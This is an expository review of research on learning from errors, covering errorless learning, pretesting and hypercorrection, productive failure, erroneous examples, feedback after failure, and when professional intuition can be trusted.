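For some people, making an error can do lasting harm to learning. The review *Memory rehabilitation* describes an influential 1994 experiment in which Baddeley and Wilson compared people with severe memory impairments, healthy older adults and healthy young adults. In one condition, participants saw the first letters of a word, such as BR, and guessed the word. In the other, called errorless learning, the experimenter immediately supplied the word, BREAD, so that participants had no chance to guess wrongly.

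People with severe memory impairments learn more from word lists when they are kept from making errors than when they guess, according to *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory*. Case studies have found the same advantage when patients learned the names of objects and ward staff, and how to program memory aids.

One explanation comes from the Hebbian model of learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* explains that this makes any response, right or wrong, more likely to recur in a similar situation. Suppose somebody guesses BROWN and hears that the answer is BREAD. A healthy person can remember that the guess was wrong, but someone with amnesia may forget the correction and keep the strengthened tendency to say BROWN.

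Therapists have extended the method to everyday tasks with several steps, guiding patients through each step with cue cards, spoken instructions and demonstrations. The evidence for some disorders can be limited. For Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory, the review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* found four studies of mixed quality. In one of them, a patient learned to enter information into an electronic memory aid more successfully without errors than by trial and error.

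Results for people with healthy memories conflict. The pilot-app paper cites a comparison that found errorless learning better for both older and young adults. But *Functional network activity during errorless and trial-and-error color-name association learning* cites reports that trial and error had stronger and longer-lasting effects for people in their twenties and for people with early-stage dementia. Some of these reports describe the benefits of errorless learning as specific to the knowledge taught, which would limit their transfer to new tasks.

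Errorless practice is also a way to teach movements. A beginning golfer might start by putting from very close to the hole and move back gradually, so that most putts go in. Supporters argue that people who rarely miss have less reason to adjust their technique consciously, which leaves their working memory free and makes the skill more stable when they do something else at the same time.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 experiments with 1,509 participants. It compared errorless practice with practice that allowed errors, and measured the difference with Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. Positive values in this table favour errorless practice, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

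| Learners | Rate of success | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.51 | 0.85* |
| Children | 1.01 | 0.66* |
| Young adults | −0.06 | 1.21 |
| With impairments | 0.80* | 0.87* |
| Without impairments | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Several of the larger values are not significant because results varied so much between experiments. For accuracy among young adults, the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.09 to 3.51, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. The results for people with impairments were more consistent but came from only four experiments on success and three on accuracy. When Wong and colleagues removed two experiments with a high risk of bias, the overall effect on accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.36, though it remained significant. They rated the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low.

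These results do not directly contradict those on error management. In most error management studies, healthy students learned software, where errors are usually visible and the undo function can reverse them. The errorless learning studies mainly tested people who have trouble remembering corrections, and children and adults learning to throw, putt, balance or walk. A person with amnesia cannot undo a wrongly guessed word in the same way.

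The two lines of research also measured different things. Wong and colleagues excluded transfer tests and included only performance at the end of practice or after a break, and they acknowledge that transfer tests might show a different pattern. Some of the original experiments did include them. In one, 30 young adults learned to throw darts, and those who practised without errors were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate on retention and transfer tests. Another, with 32 adults throwing tennis balls, also favoured errorless practice, but its comparison group received explicit instruction, so the difference may not be due to errors.

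## Does failing before being taught improve understanding?

A student who guesses that the capital of Suriname is Georgetown, and then learns that it is Paramaribo, may remember the right answer better for having guessed, but this only corrects a single error. Suppose another student tries to invent a measure of how consistent a footballer is, fails, and then learns about standard deviation. The failure might help the student see why the formula has the form it does, and so use it in problems the teacher never mentioned.

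### Remembering a corrected answer

Errorful generation means producing a wrong answer and then receiving the right one. *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning* (Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia, 2021) describes the usual experiment. People see a cue such as "taste – ?" and guess the missing word before the answer, "mouth", appears. Almost all of these guesses are wrong, because people haven't seen the pairs before. They study other pairs without guessing. After an unrelated task, they see each cue again and try to recall its partner. They usually recall more of the pairs they guessed at than of those they only studied, an advantage called the pretesting effect.

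Guessing helps only if the learner then sees the right answer. According to Mera and colleagues, telling learners only that they were wrong does not help. The kind of test matters too. With unrelated words, guessing improved scores when people chose the answer from a list, but not when they had to recall it. Learners also tend to misjudge how well guessing works. In one experiment, most participants thought they had learned more without errors, although they had just done better after guessing.

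*Pretesting effects for facts reflect lexical over semantic or structural features* (Pan and Siauw, 2026) examined whether guessing a missing word improves memory for anything besides that word. In the first experiment, 50 adults learned 32 facts. They read half of the facts in full and guessed a missing word in the others, as in "_____ is the capital of Jamaica", before learning the answer. They were later tested on either the word they had guessed at (Kingston) or another word in the same fact (Jamaica). In this and several similar experiments, guessing at a name such as Kingston improved memory for the other word but did not consistently improve memory for the name itself. When the two key words in a fact were about equally common, guessing at either word improved memory for both.

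Even then, the benefit extended only to another part of the same sentence. With longer texts, it may not extend that far. Pan and Siauw cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which guessing before reading a passage significantly improved memory only for the information the questions covered. They also note that the effect is not always consistent and pretesting has failed to improve learning from live lessons. Deliberate errors may be even less reliable, since *Erring on the Side of Caution* reports two failed attempts to replicate their benefit.

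### Confident errors

People are more likely to correct an error if they were confident when they made it, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), people answered general-knowledge questions about science, rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one. Half answered the same questions again immediately, and half a week later. The effect was still present after a week, but some of the confident errors had returned. Testing people right after a correction can therefore overstate how lastingly it has fixed a confident misconception.

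One explanation for hypercorrection is surprise, since hearing "wrong" is more informative the more confident the learner was, as calculated earlier. But confident learners may also know more about the subject. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* reports that, in a college horticulture class, students who already knew more about the material tended to be more confident in their errors and to correct them more effectively. They may have remembered the right answer because it fitted what they knew, whether or not it surprised them.

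In 2022, Corral and Carpenter tested whether hypercorrection carries over to new questions. As Nebel describes in *Confident and Wrong*, university students answered questions about a course they were about to take, rated their confidence and immediately learned the right answers. They showed the usual hypercorrection effect when they repeated the same test, but not on a test at the end of the course that included different questions on the same concepts. Months of teaching might have hidden the effect, so the researchers ran another experiment in which students received the new questions straight after the corrections. The results were nearly identical.

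The experiments show that the advantage of confident errors over hesitant ones was limited to the original questions. Nebel concludes that students can apply corrections in new contexts, but the absence of this advantage on new questions doesn't establish that. If students do equally well on new questions after both kinds of error, the corrections may have helped in both cases or in neither. Only a comparison with students who never saw the corrections could show which.

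### A lesson on variance

Productive failure is a teaching design in which students try a problem they can't yet solve, then receive instruction that builds on their attempts. The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed it and tested it in a 2012 study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore. *Productive Failure*, by Kapur and Roll, describes the study in detail.

The students first spent 40 minutes on a problem about three strikers. A table listed the goals each had scored in each of 20 seasons, and the students had to devise a formula to show which striker was the most consistent. Each striker scored 280 goals, an average of 14 a season, with 9 in his worst season and 19 in his best, so the simplest measures, the average and the range, don't separate them.

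A student might next add up how far each season was above or below the average, but the positive and negative distances cancel out, so the total is zero for every striker. Adding up the sizes of the changes from one season to the next gives different totals, but these depend on the order of the seasons. Mike Arwen's changes add up to 84 goals, but they would add up to only 10 if his 20 seasons were sorted from fewest goals to most.

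The groups produced six solutions each on average, but none found the standard formula. The teacher then compared their solutions before working through the standard one, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The result is 2.39 for Dave Backhand, 2.63 for Arwen and 3.45 for Ivan Right, so Backhand is the most consistent. Squaring prevents the distances from cancelling out, and the order of the seasons no longer matters. A student whose own formula failed for one of these reasons can see what the squaring is for. The lesson ended with three practice problems.

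Other classes had the same teacher and the same four 50-minute periods, but began with instruction. The teacher explained the formula through worked examples, and after each one the students solved a similar problem and discussed their errors. They then applied the formula to the striker problem and did the same three practice problems.

The next day, everyone took a test. Some questions required students to calculate a standard deviation, and others to explain the formula or repair a faulty measure of consistency. The transfer questions covered normalisation, which neither group had studied. Normalisation puts values from different data sets on a common scale, for example by expressing a striker's total as a number of standard deviations above the league average. The students who had failed first calculated about as well as the others and did significantly better on the understanding and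 transfer questions.

Normalisation required students to use the standard deviation in a way nobody had taught them, so the result is some evidence of adaptive transfer, although the test covered the same topic and came only a day later. It is weaker evidence that failure caused the gain. Kapur compared whole classes instead of assigning students at random, and only the productive-failure classes saw their teacher compare several faulty formulas with the right one. That comparison might have helped even students who had never attempted the problem.

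### The average effect

A 2021 meta-analysis by Kapur and Tanmay Sinha, which Kapur and Roll summarise, combined 53 studies with more than 12,000 participants. It included 166 comparisons between solving problems before instruction and solving them afterwards. Students who started with problems scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual knowledge and transfer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), so the average student in that group would outscore about 64% of those who started with instruction. On procedural skill, such as carrying out a calculation, there was practically no difference (−0.03).

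Sinha and Kapur scored each lesson on seven features, including whether students worked in groups and whether the teacher built on their solutions. The effect was larger, up to 0.58, in lessons that followed Kapur's design closely. But for children in grades 2 to 5, the average effect was −0.09, slightly in favour of instruction first. Instruction first also worked better for teaching general skills, such as designing a fair experiment.

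The search for studies began with articles that cited Kapur's work, so it could have missed experiments that compared the same two sequences for other reasons. Sinha and Kapur also estimate an effect of 0.87 after adjusting for publication bias. The figure of 0.36 is safer, because the method behind the 0.87 uses only statistically significant results and can overstate the average when the effect varies from study to study.

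Solving problems before instruction may also help for reasons unrelated to failure. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) combines 118 comparisons of ways to prepare students for instruction. Students who solved problems without help did no better than those who had help, with a difference of −0.08. Their advantage over students who prepared in other ways, such as reading worked examples, was 0.22 and not statistically significant. If failing were essential, help that prevented some failures should have reduced the benefit. According to *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), even students who only observed the problem solving could use their prior knowledge to learn more from the lesson that followed.

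### When instruction first works better

The main objection comes from cognitive load theory, developed by the psychologist John Sweller and others. It holds that people can process only about four new pieces of information at once, although they can draw freely on what they already know. A beginner who searches for a solution may use up this capacity and learn little from either the search or the lesson after it. The theory therefore implies that instruction should come first when a task requires beginners to handle many connected elements at once.

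Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, tested this prediction by asking Australian children aged about ten to find the most efficient light bulb. If bulb A turns 30 joules of electrical energy into 15 joules of light and bulb B turns 20 into 12, A gives more light, but B is more efficient because it converts 60% of its energy instead of 50%. Ashman and colleagues counted eight elements that a child had to combine. In a second experiment, they gave the heat each bulb produced instead of the light. The children first had to subtract to find the light, which raised the count to twelve.

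The first experiment included 64 children and the second 71, randomly assigned to two groups. One group worked on problems for 15 minutes while the other read an unrelated text. All the children then attended the same 25-minute lesson, after which the groups swapped tasks. They took a test six days later in the first experiment and one day later in the second. The table gives the average test scores as percentages, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

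| Experiment and questions | Problems first | Instruction first | Advantage of instruction first (d) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, similar to training | 50 | 71 | 0.56* |
| 1, transfer | 30 | 41 | 0.47 |
| 2, similar to training | 45 | 65 | 0.57* |
| 2, transfer | 38 | 56 | 0.56* |

Some transfer questions were about electric fans instead of bulbs, and others included irrelevant figures or needed a different first step, so they mixed analogical and adaptive transfer. Failing first did not help on either set of questions.

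Sweller had explained this design in a 2017 interview with Lovell, arguing that researchers who want to find out whether the order matters must change only the order. He said that when experiments do this with beginners, using worked examples and problems, the results always favour giving the examples first. He accepts that the result reverses for learners who know enough to manage without the examples. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, likewise suggest that the use of investigations in science lessons should depend on how complex the material is for the particular students.

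But changing the order can also change what students do last. In the experiments by Ashman and colleagues, children who started with instruction could then practise the method on a booklet of problems, while the others read about deep-sea organisms. In Kapur's study, both groups finished with the same practice. The Australian tests also gave marks mainly for correct calculations, and the meta-analysis found that starting with problems did not improve calculation. Each of these points could explain part of the disadvantage, but neither shows that failing first helps children of this age.

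### Is the reply testable?

Kapur replies that putting the problems first is not enough to make a lesson productive failure. In *When Productive Failure Fails*, Sinha and Kapur (2019) checked how closely 60 earlier comparisons of problem-first and instruction-first lessons had followed the productive failure design.

| Result for problems first | Comparisons | Teacher built on students' solutions | Students worked in groups |
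|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better | 36 | 64% | 69% |
| No significant difference | 17 | 35% | 53% |
| Worse | 7 | 0% | 0% |

None of the seven comparisons that favoured instruction included either feature. Ashman and colleagues published their experiments too late for this review, but their pupils also worked alone. They all received the same lesson, although it discussed the most common wrong answer. In 13 of the comparisons in the table, starting with problems worked better even though the teacher did not build on students' solutions, which is evidence against a strict version of the reply.

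The pattern could have another cause. In the 2021 meta-analysis, comparisons with random assignment had on average 32% of the design's features, while those between whole classes had 77%. The lessons closest to Kapur's design therefore mostly came from the studies with the weakest controls, where a different teacher or extra help could also explain the gains. The average effect was not significantly larger in those studies, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show whether the design or the other differences produced the gains.

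A randomised experiment could test whether failing before being taught improves understanding. Researchers would give everyone the same problem, the same instruction built around wrong solutions and the same final practice, varying only whether the problem came before the instruction. Students who already know the formula would use it, so they would produce no wrong solutions for the teacher to discuss. The teacher could instead show both groups typical wrong solutions from earlier classes.

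Loibl and Leuders (2025), in *Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning?*, studied how students learn to revise a probability in light of new evidence, which is called Bayesian reasoning. They assigned 75 students to four groups, varying whether students tried problems before or after instruction and whether the instruction included typical wrong solutions. Neither made a significant difference, although both had in earlier studies on teaching variance. The groups averaged fewer than 20 students, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect size as small as 0.36.

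Loibl and Leuders suggest that their students recalled what they knew about probability but did not explore the problem or notice what they were missing. They also suggest that the wrong solutions in the lesson did not match the students' own. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers could find some departure from the design after almost any disappointing result. Such explanations are testable only if researchers decide beforehand what a faithful lesson requires, and check that the lesson met those requirements before they look at the test scores.

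Poor fidelity to the design is probably not the whole explanation for younger children's results. In a study of 228 fifth-graders, starting with problems brought no advantage, even though the teacher compared incomplete solutions with the correct one and some of the children worked in pairs. Even where the design works, it may be hard to adopt. Kapur told Education Week (2024) that teachers in Singapore took about two to three years to learn it.

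### Using errors to prepare for an exam

*Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test* (Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested learning from errors in a more ordinary setting, a New York City school. The two-year study followed two cohorts of about 88 eighth-grade students who attended extra lessons before the state's Algebra 1 exam. The students had already covered the material in their regular classes, so the study did not test productive failure, in which students attempt problems before any teaching.

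Every student used both methods, one for questions about algebra and the other for questions about functions. In explicit instruction, the teacher taught for eight 45-minute sessions. In learning from errors, the students took short tests of past exam questions in four sessions. After each test, the teacher received a list of the students' errors and spent the next session on them. In the second year, the four teachers swapped the methods between the two topics.

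Compared with an earlier version of the exam, students' scores rose by 10.6 percentage points on topics taught through errors and by 12.7 points on topics taught by explicit instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant. Metcalfe and colleagues emphasise the gain per hour of teaching, which was higher with errors (3.5 points versus 2.1) because the teachers taught for only half as long. But students spent eight sessions on each method, so they learned no faster from errors.

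The exam contained new questions, so the gains reflected more than students correcting their earlier mistakes. But the questions were of a familiar kind, on topics the students had practised, so students could have improved without becoming better prepared for unfamiliar problems. The study also didn't include students who attended no extra lessons, so part of both gains probably came from regular mathematics classes.

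The results of learning from errors also depended on the teacher. All four teachers' students made similar gains per hour with explicit instruction. When the teachers taught from errors, one teacher's students gained far more than another's, although both teachers concentrated on the questions that most students had got wrong. Metcalfe and colleagues used video recordings to measure how much time the teachers spent on each student's errors and how they used it. Students learned more when a teacher spent longer discussing with them why they had made an error. Extra time working towards the correct solution together made no difference, and students learned less when teachers spent longer lecturing about their errors.

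Metcalfe and colleagues observed these teaching styles but did not assign them, and with four teachers it is difficult to separate the effect of the style from that of the teacher. But if the two who discussed errors most were better teachers overall, their students should also have gained more from explicit instruction, and they did not. To better test whether these discussions improve judgment, an experiment could train teachers to discuss the reasons for errors and then give their students unfamiliar problems.

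## Do people learn more from their own errors or from other people's?

If students learn as much from a class discussion of a classmate's error as the classmate does, a teacher could collect the most instructive errors once and show them to every later class. Productive failure and error management training instead have learners make the errors themselves, which takes time and can be discouraging.

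### Failing in person

In 2014, Kapur compared learning from one's own errors with learning from other people's, using 136 eighth-grade students from two schools in Singapore. One group tried to solve a problem about variance before being taught the concept, and produced only incorrect or inferior solutions. The other group evaluated those solutions instead of attempting the problem. Both groups then received the same instruction. After Kapur adjusted for differences in ability and prior knowledge, the students who had attempted the problem did better on conceptual understanding and transfer, and no worse on routine procedures.

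In his 2012 study, only the productive-failure classes saw their teacher compare faulty formulas with the right one, which could have explained their advantage. In 2014 both groups worked with faulty solutions before the lesson, so contact with wrong answers can't explain the difference between them. But the students who attempted the problem reported more mental effort and more interest in learning the correct solution. Attempting a problem may make people curious whether or not they fail, so the benefit could come from trying rather than from being wrong.

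Memory research gives some support to this suspicion. *Learning from one's own errors and those of others* (Metcalfe and Xu, 2017) reports three experiments in which people recalled a correct answer better if they had responded aloud themselves than if they had heard another person respond. Responding helped whether the response was right or wrong.

Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020) found that examples of another person's failure can also prepare students effectively for a lesson (*Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*). Watching that person work towards the failed solution was no more effective than seeing only the solution, and the examples worked better when the students resembled the person who had failed. A year later, the same researchers still found no conclusive evidence that producing one's own solutions explains the benefits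 of productive failure (*Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*).

### Making errors on purpose

Wong compared learning from one's own errors with learning from other people's by having students make errors deliberately. Each of her three experiments involved 40 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore. They studied two 320-word texts, one about cyclones and one about vaccines, for 25 minutes each, using a different method for each text.

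The students rewrote each sentence of one text to include a plausible error, then crossed out the error and wrote the correct words. Given "Bats are mammals that fly", a student might write that bats are birds, then replace "birds" with "mammals". In the first two experiments, students wrote correct paraphrases of the other text, such as "warm-blooded animals with fur" for "mammals".

In the third experiment, the students received a second copy of the other text, with an error in every sentence that students in the second experiment had made. The new students compared the copy with the original, corrected each error and then wrote correct paraphrases as well. All three differences in this table are statistically significant.

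| Test | After own deliberate errors | After the other method | d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Recall of the text (out of 45) | 11.60 | 9.13 (paraphrasing) | 0.47 |
| 2. Far transfer (out of 4) | 2.85 | 2.23 (paraphrasing) | 0.49 |
| 3. Far transfer (out of 4) | 2.80 | 2.03 (correcting others' errors and paraphrasing) | 0.61 |

One transfer question was about foresters who burn dry bush under controlled conditions to prevent wildfires. Participants were told that this relies on the same principle as inoculation and were asked how the burning works. A good answer adapted the idea of a small, deliberate infection by explaining that small fires remove the fuel a large fire would need.

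Forestry is remote from medicine, so this is far transfer. But the principle is the same in both fields, so the transfer is analogical, not the adaptive kind that best indicates judgment. The question also pointed out the connection, so students only had to recall the principle and apply it. Wong acknowledges that better memory of the texts may have contributed to the gain.

Only the third of the three experiments compares people's own errors with other people's, and the two methods also differed in other ways. A student who has both versions of a sentence can see that "birds" has replaced "mammals" without thinking about bats. Inventing a plausible falsehood requires more thought. A student who considers writing "Bats are mammals that swim" has to ask whether bats can swim (they can), and may realise that they don't know. The students who corrected others' errors also had more to do in their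 25 minutes, because they wrote paraphrases too. They scored no higher than the students in the second experiment who only paraphrased, so correcting errors in this way had no detectable benefit.

Most students did not notice that making errors had helped them. After the test in the second experiment, 34 of the 40 rated paraphrasing at least as effective as making deliberate errors, but only 18 had scored at least as well after paraphrasing.

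### Two failed replications

The evidence that deliberate errors help people learn comes from a single research group. In 2022, Wong and Lim reported that students recalled scientific definitions 1.30 standard deviations better after making and correcting errors in them than after copying them. That is more than twice the average benefit of practice tests, one of the best-established effects in research on memory.

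*Erring on the Side of Caution* describes two attempts by other researchers to reproduce the effect. In the first, 45 students in Southampton learned 36 definitions from biology and neuroscience, half by making and correcting errors and half by copying and underlining. They recalled 38.3% of the definitions they learned through errors and 38.1% of those they copied, averaged across tests on the same day and two days later.

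The second experiment was run online and used 90 trivia facts. For example, a participant who read that the sunfish can produce more eggs than any other known vertebrate might deliberately type "carp" and then correct it. The 46 adults recalled 71.0% of the facts they had made errors on and 72.1% of those they had copied. When the researchers combined the immediate tests from both experiments, the results were about six times as likely if deliberate errors made no difference as if they made some difference.

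The researchers consider several reasons for the conflict. Students in Singapore may be more used to learning from errors, and may therefore have made more useful ones. The Southampton students knew little about the material, so they may have struggled to invent plausible errors, although this was not a problem with the trivia facts. The original effect could also be a false positive. The researchers asked for the original data so they could compare the students' errors, but could not obtain it.

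Neither replication tested transfer or included other people's errors, so neither directly contradicts the far-transfer results. But if those results depend partly on better memory for the text, the failure to find better memory makes them less secure. The advantage of 0.61 over correcting others' errors needs confirmation from another laboratory before teachers rely on it.

Deliberate errors at least seemed harmless. Participants rarely repeated them in the tests, where these errors made up about 1% of the wrong answers in Southampton and 12% online. Overall recall was no worse than after copying.

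### When somebody explains the error

Wong's students corrected their peers' errors without having to explain the errors. In lessons, teachers may use an erroneous example, which is a piece of work containing a mistake, and have students find the mistake, correct it or explain why it is wrong.

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from experiments in 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with solving problems. Students learned more from erroneous examples, but only by 0.136 standard deviations, so the average student who studied them would outscore about 55% of the comparison group.

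Erroneous examples helped significantly more when lessons included explanations of the errors, or prompts for students to explain them, than when they included neither. This is consistent with the New York algebra lessons, where students learned more from teachers who spent longer discussing why an error had occurred. An explanation can also include a rule that applies to other cases, such as always subtracting the bottom digit from the top one.

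We can't tell from the average of 0.136 whether people learn more from their own errors or from other people's, because it mixes two comparisons. Students who study correct examples may not see any errors, while students who solve problems often make their own.

Other research suggests that erroneous examples may not be worth using with some students. According to the education blog Learning and the Brain, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023) covered 43 studies, mostly of algebra and geometry in middle and high schools. Worked examples were more effective when students saw only correct ones, and when nobody asked students to explain them. The researchers suspect that students with mistaken prior knowledge produce poor explanations. That problem would not affect lessons in which the teacher supplies the explanation, which Alemdag and colleagues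 also counted.

In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no benefit for undergraduates who used an online fraction tutor. A review of 40 studies, which UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning* summarises for university teachers, concluded that the results depend on the task's complexity, the learner's prior knowledge, prompts and feedback.

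### Learning less from "wrong" than from "right"

Kapur's students received instruction after their failed attempts, and Wong's had the correct text in front of them. The psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach studied learning without such help. In the five studies in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), 1,674 people answered questions with two possible answers and were told only whether they were right or wrong. Either response revealed the correct answer, but people learned less from being told they were wrong.

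In one version of the task, players see two invented symbols and guess which one represents an animal. The experimenters tell them at random that they were right or wrong. Later, the players see the same two symbols and must choose the one that represents a non-living object. Players who were told they were right should now choose the other symbol, and players who were told they were wrong should choose the same one again.

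Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach write in *You Think Failure is Hard?* that more than 300 telemarketers played a version about customer service. One question was whether poor service costs US companies about $60 billion or $90 billion a year. Telemarketers who heard they were wrong did no better than chance on the later test.

The test measures only whether people can use the feedback they just received about the same two options, so it is closer to a test of repair than of transfer. It still matters for transfer, because people who learn nothing from an error cannot apply its lesson elsewhere.

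Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach propose that people learn less from failure because it threatens their self-esteem, which makes them "tune out." In one of their studies, people who were told their choices were wrong later remembered fewer of those choices than people who received no feedback. In another, people reported lower self-esteem after failure than after success, and this difference helped to account statistically for how much less they learned from failure.

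In another study by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, half the participants watched somebody else play. The players learned less from their own failures than from their own successes, but the observers learned equally well from the other person's failures and successes. The researchers conclude that people pay more attention to other people's failures than to their own.

However, even if people learn equally from others' failures and successes, they may not learn more from others' failures than from their own. Suppose players score 85% after success and 60% after failure, while observers score 60% after both. Both groups learned equally from failure, and the observers show no gap only because they learned less from success. This is a realistic possibility, because Metcalfe and Xu found that people remember an answer better after responding themselves.

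### Ego, harder inferences or missing corrections?

Nina Keith and Michael Frese, whose research on error management had suggested the opposite, were among those who repeated the experiment. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments using the invented symbols, with 260 adults in each. They published their hypotheses and plans before collecting the data.

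The first experiment varied how the researchers described the payment. Some participants were guaranteed 50 cents and could gain another 50 cents for each of three test questions they answered correctly. Others started with two dollars and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer, so the same score earned the same pay in both groups. In the second experiment, half the participants also received corrective feedback after each guess. Random guessing on the test would give an average score of 50%.

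| Condition | Score after "wrong" | Score after "right" | Advantage of "right" (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment described as gains | 51.6% | 88.2% | 1.23 | 0.85 to 1.60 |
| Payment described as losses | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.26 | −0.09 to 0.61 |
| No corrective feedback | 61.6% | 86.2% | 0.71 | 0.35 to 1.06 |
| Corrective feedback | 74.8% | 84.9% | 0.31 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

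The first and third rows repeat the original conditions and confirm the original finding. In the other two, the difference between success and failure was not statistically significant, but it may still exist, since both confidence intervals include effects as large as 0.6. In no condition did people learn more from failure than from success.

Describing the payment as losses clearly reduced the gap between scores after "right" and scores after "wrong" (p < .001), though about a third of the reduction came from lower scores after "right" rather than higher scores after "wrong". The evidence that corrective feedback reduced the gap is weaker (p = .084). If corrections had no effect on the gap, chance would still produce a change at least this large about 8% of the time. The result became significant (p = .033) only when the researchers accounted for participants' attitudes to errors and tendency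 towards negative emotions. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that corrections reduce the gap.

Describing payments as losses may have had its effect by overriding people's impulse to tune out, as Keith and colleagues expected. But the threat of loss could also have motivated people to work out what "wrong" implied, whether or not their self-esteem was at stake.

Gok and Fyfe (2022), in *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, tested the ego explanation more directly. They told some participants that they had answered incorrectly and others only that the answer was incorrect, expecting the impersonal wording to reduce the gap between scores after success and scores after failure. The 203 undergraduates averaged 94% after success and 72% after failure, and the wording did not significantly change that gap.

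In a second experiment, Gok and Fyfe asked 324 online workers how much the first round had undermined their self-esteem. Those who had failed did not report significantly more damage than those who had succeeded, and their answers did not explain why they learned less. This is only moderate evidence against the ego explanation, because the feedback screen may have confused people about which answer was correct. People scored 73% after success, which is unusually low, and 65% after failure.

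The game also may not threaten anyone's ego much. Keith and colleagues point out that participants can only guess at the meaning of an invented symbol, so they have no reason to feel they should have known better. A wrong guess like this has little in common with a failed operation or a lost customer.

Learning from failure takes a harder inference than learning from success, even when nobody's pride is hurt. People who are told they were right only have to remember their choice, while people who are told they were wrong have to work out that the other answer was right and then remember an option they did not choose. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach now treat this difficulty as a barrier to learning separate from hurt pride. When they added a message explaining that the correct answer was the one not chosen, people learned more from failure.

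They also found that people undervalue information about failure in a game where nobody has failed. One box contains a gain of 80 cents, another a gain of 20 cents and a third a loss of one cent. Before choosing a box, a player can learn the location of either the 20-cent gain or the loss. A player who knows where the loss is can choose between the other two boxes and win 50 cents on average. A player who knows where the 20-cent gain is does best by picking one of the other two, which yields 39.5 cents on average. About a third of players still asked for the location of the 20-cent gain.

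The harder inference that failure requires cannot fully explain why people learn less from it. In the 2019 research, people still learned less from failure when it was less mentally demanding to learn from than success. The harder inference also makes it hard to explain why observers, who had to make the same inference from another person's failure, showed no gap between learning from failure and learning from success, though this could be because they benefited less from success.

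The most informative test comes from *Learning from failure* (2024), which reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 participants. People learned less from failure than from success, whether the feedback referred to them or to the answer, and whether they expected the task to be easy or hard. But this disadvantage disappeared when the task followed a rule and participants received a brief lesson on the rule after the feedback, the same order as in productive failure. In some conditions, those who had failed even learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

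The lack of corrections is therefore the best explanation for why people learned so little from failure in these experiments. It probably matters because learners who aren't given the answer have to infer it, which is harder. Ego may add to the problem when a failure is public or has serious consequences, but the evidence for its role in these games is inconsistent. Teachers have a stronger case for correcting and explaining errors than for making every student commit them. Kapur's experiment suggests that students also benefit from attempting a problem themselves, but it does not show that the attempt has to fail.

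## When does feedback on errors improve professional judgment?

A teacher who knows the right answer can correct an error within minutes, but at work often nobody knows the right answer. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an investor may wait years to find out whether a decision was sound. Luck also affects the results. A patient can die after a faultless operation or survive a careless one, so professionals who learn from bad results may not be learning from errors.

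### What makes experience trustworthy

According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, professionals can trust their intuition only if their work contains reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen, and they have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were good, and the two had expected to disagree. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

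Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a course to teach the cues to new nurses, who no longer had to discover them case by case.

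Share prices fail the first condition. If traders could use public information to predict that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it, so a trader can get feedback for decades without finding a cue to learn. Long-term political forecasting appears to fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts for years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

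Feedback can also be plentiful and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had an intuition that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. Many of the patients fell ill because he had infected them, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

Even accurate feedback may not change how someone judges the next case. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt sure he understood each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

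A person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein consider such uneven expertise typical. This unevenness limits transfer even within a profession, because good feedback on short-term judgments can make people overconfident about long-term ones.

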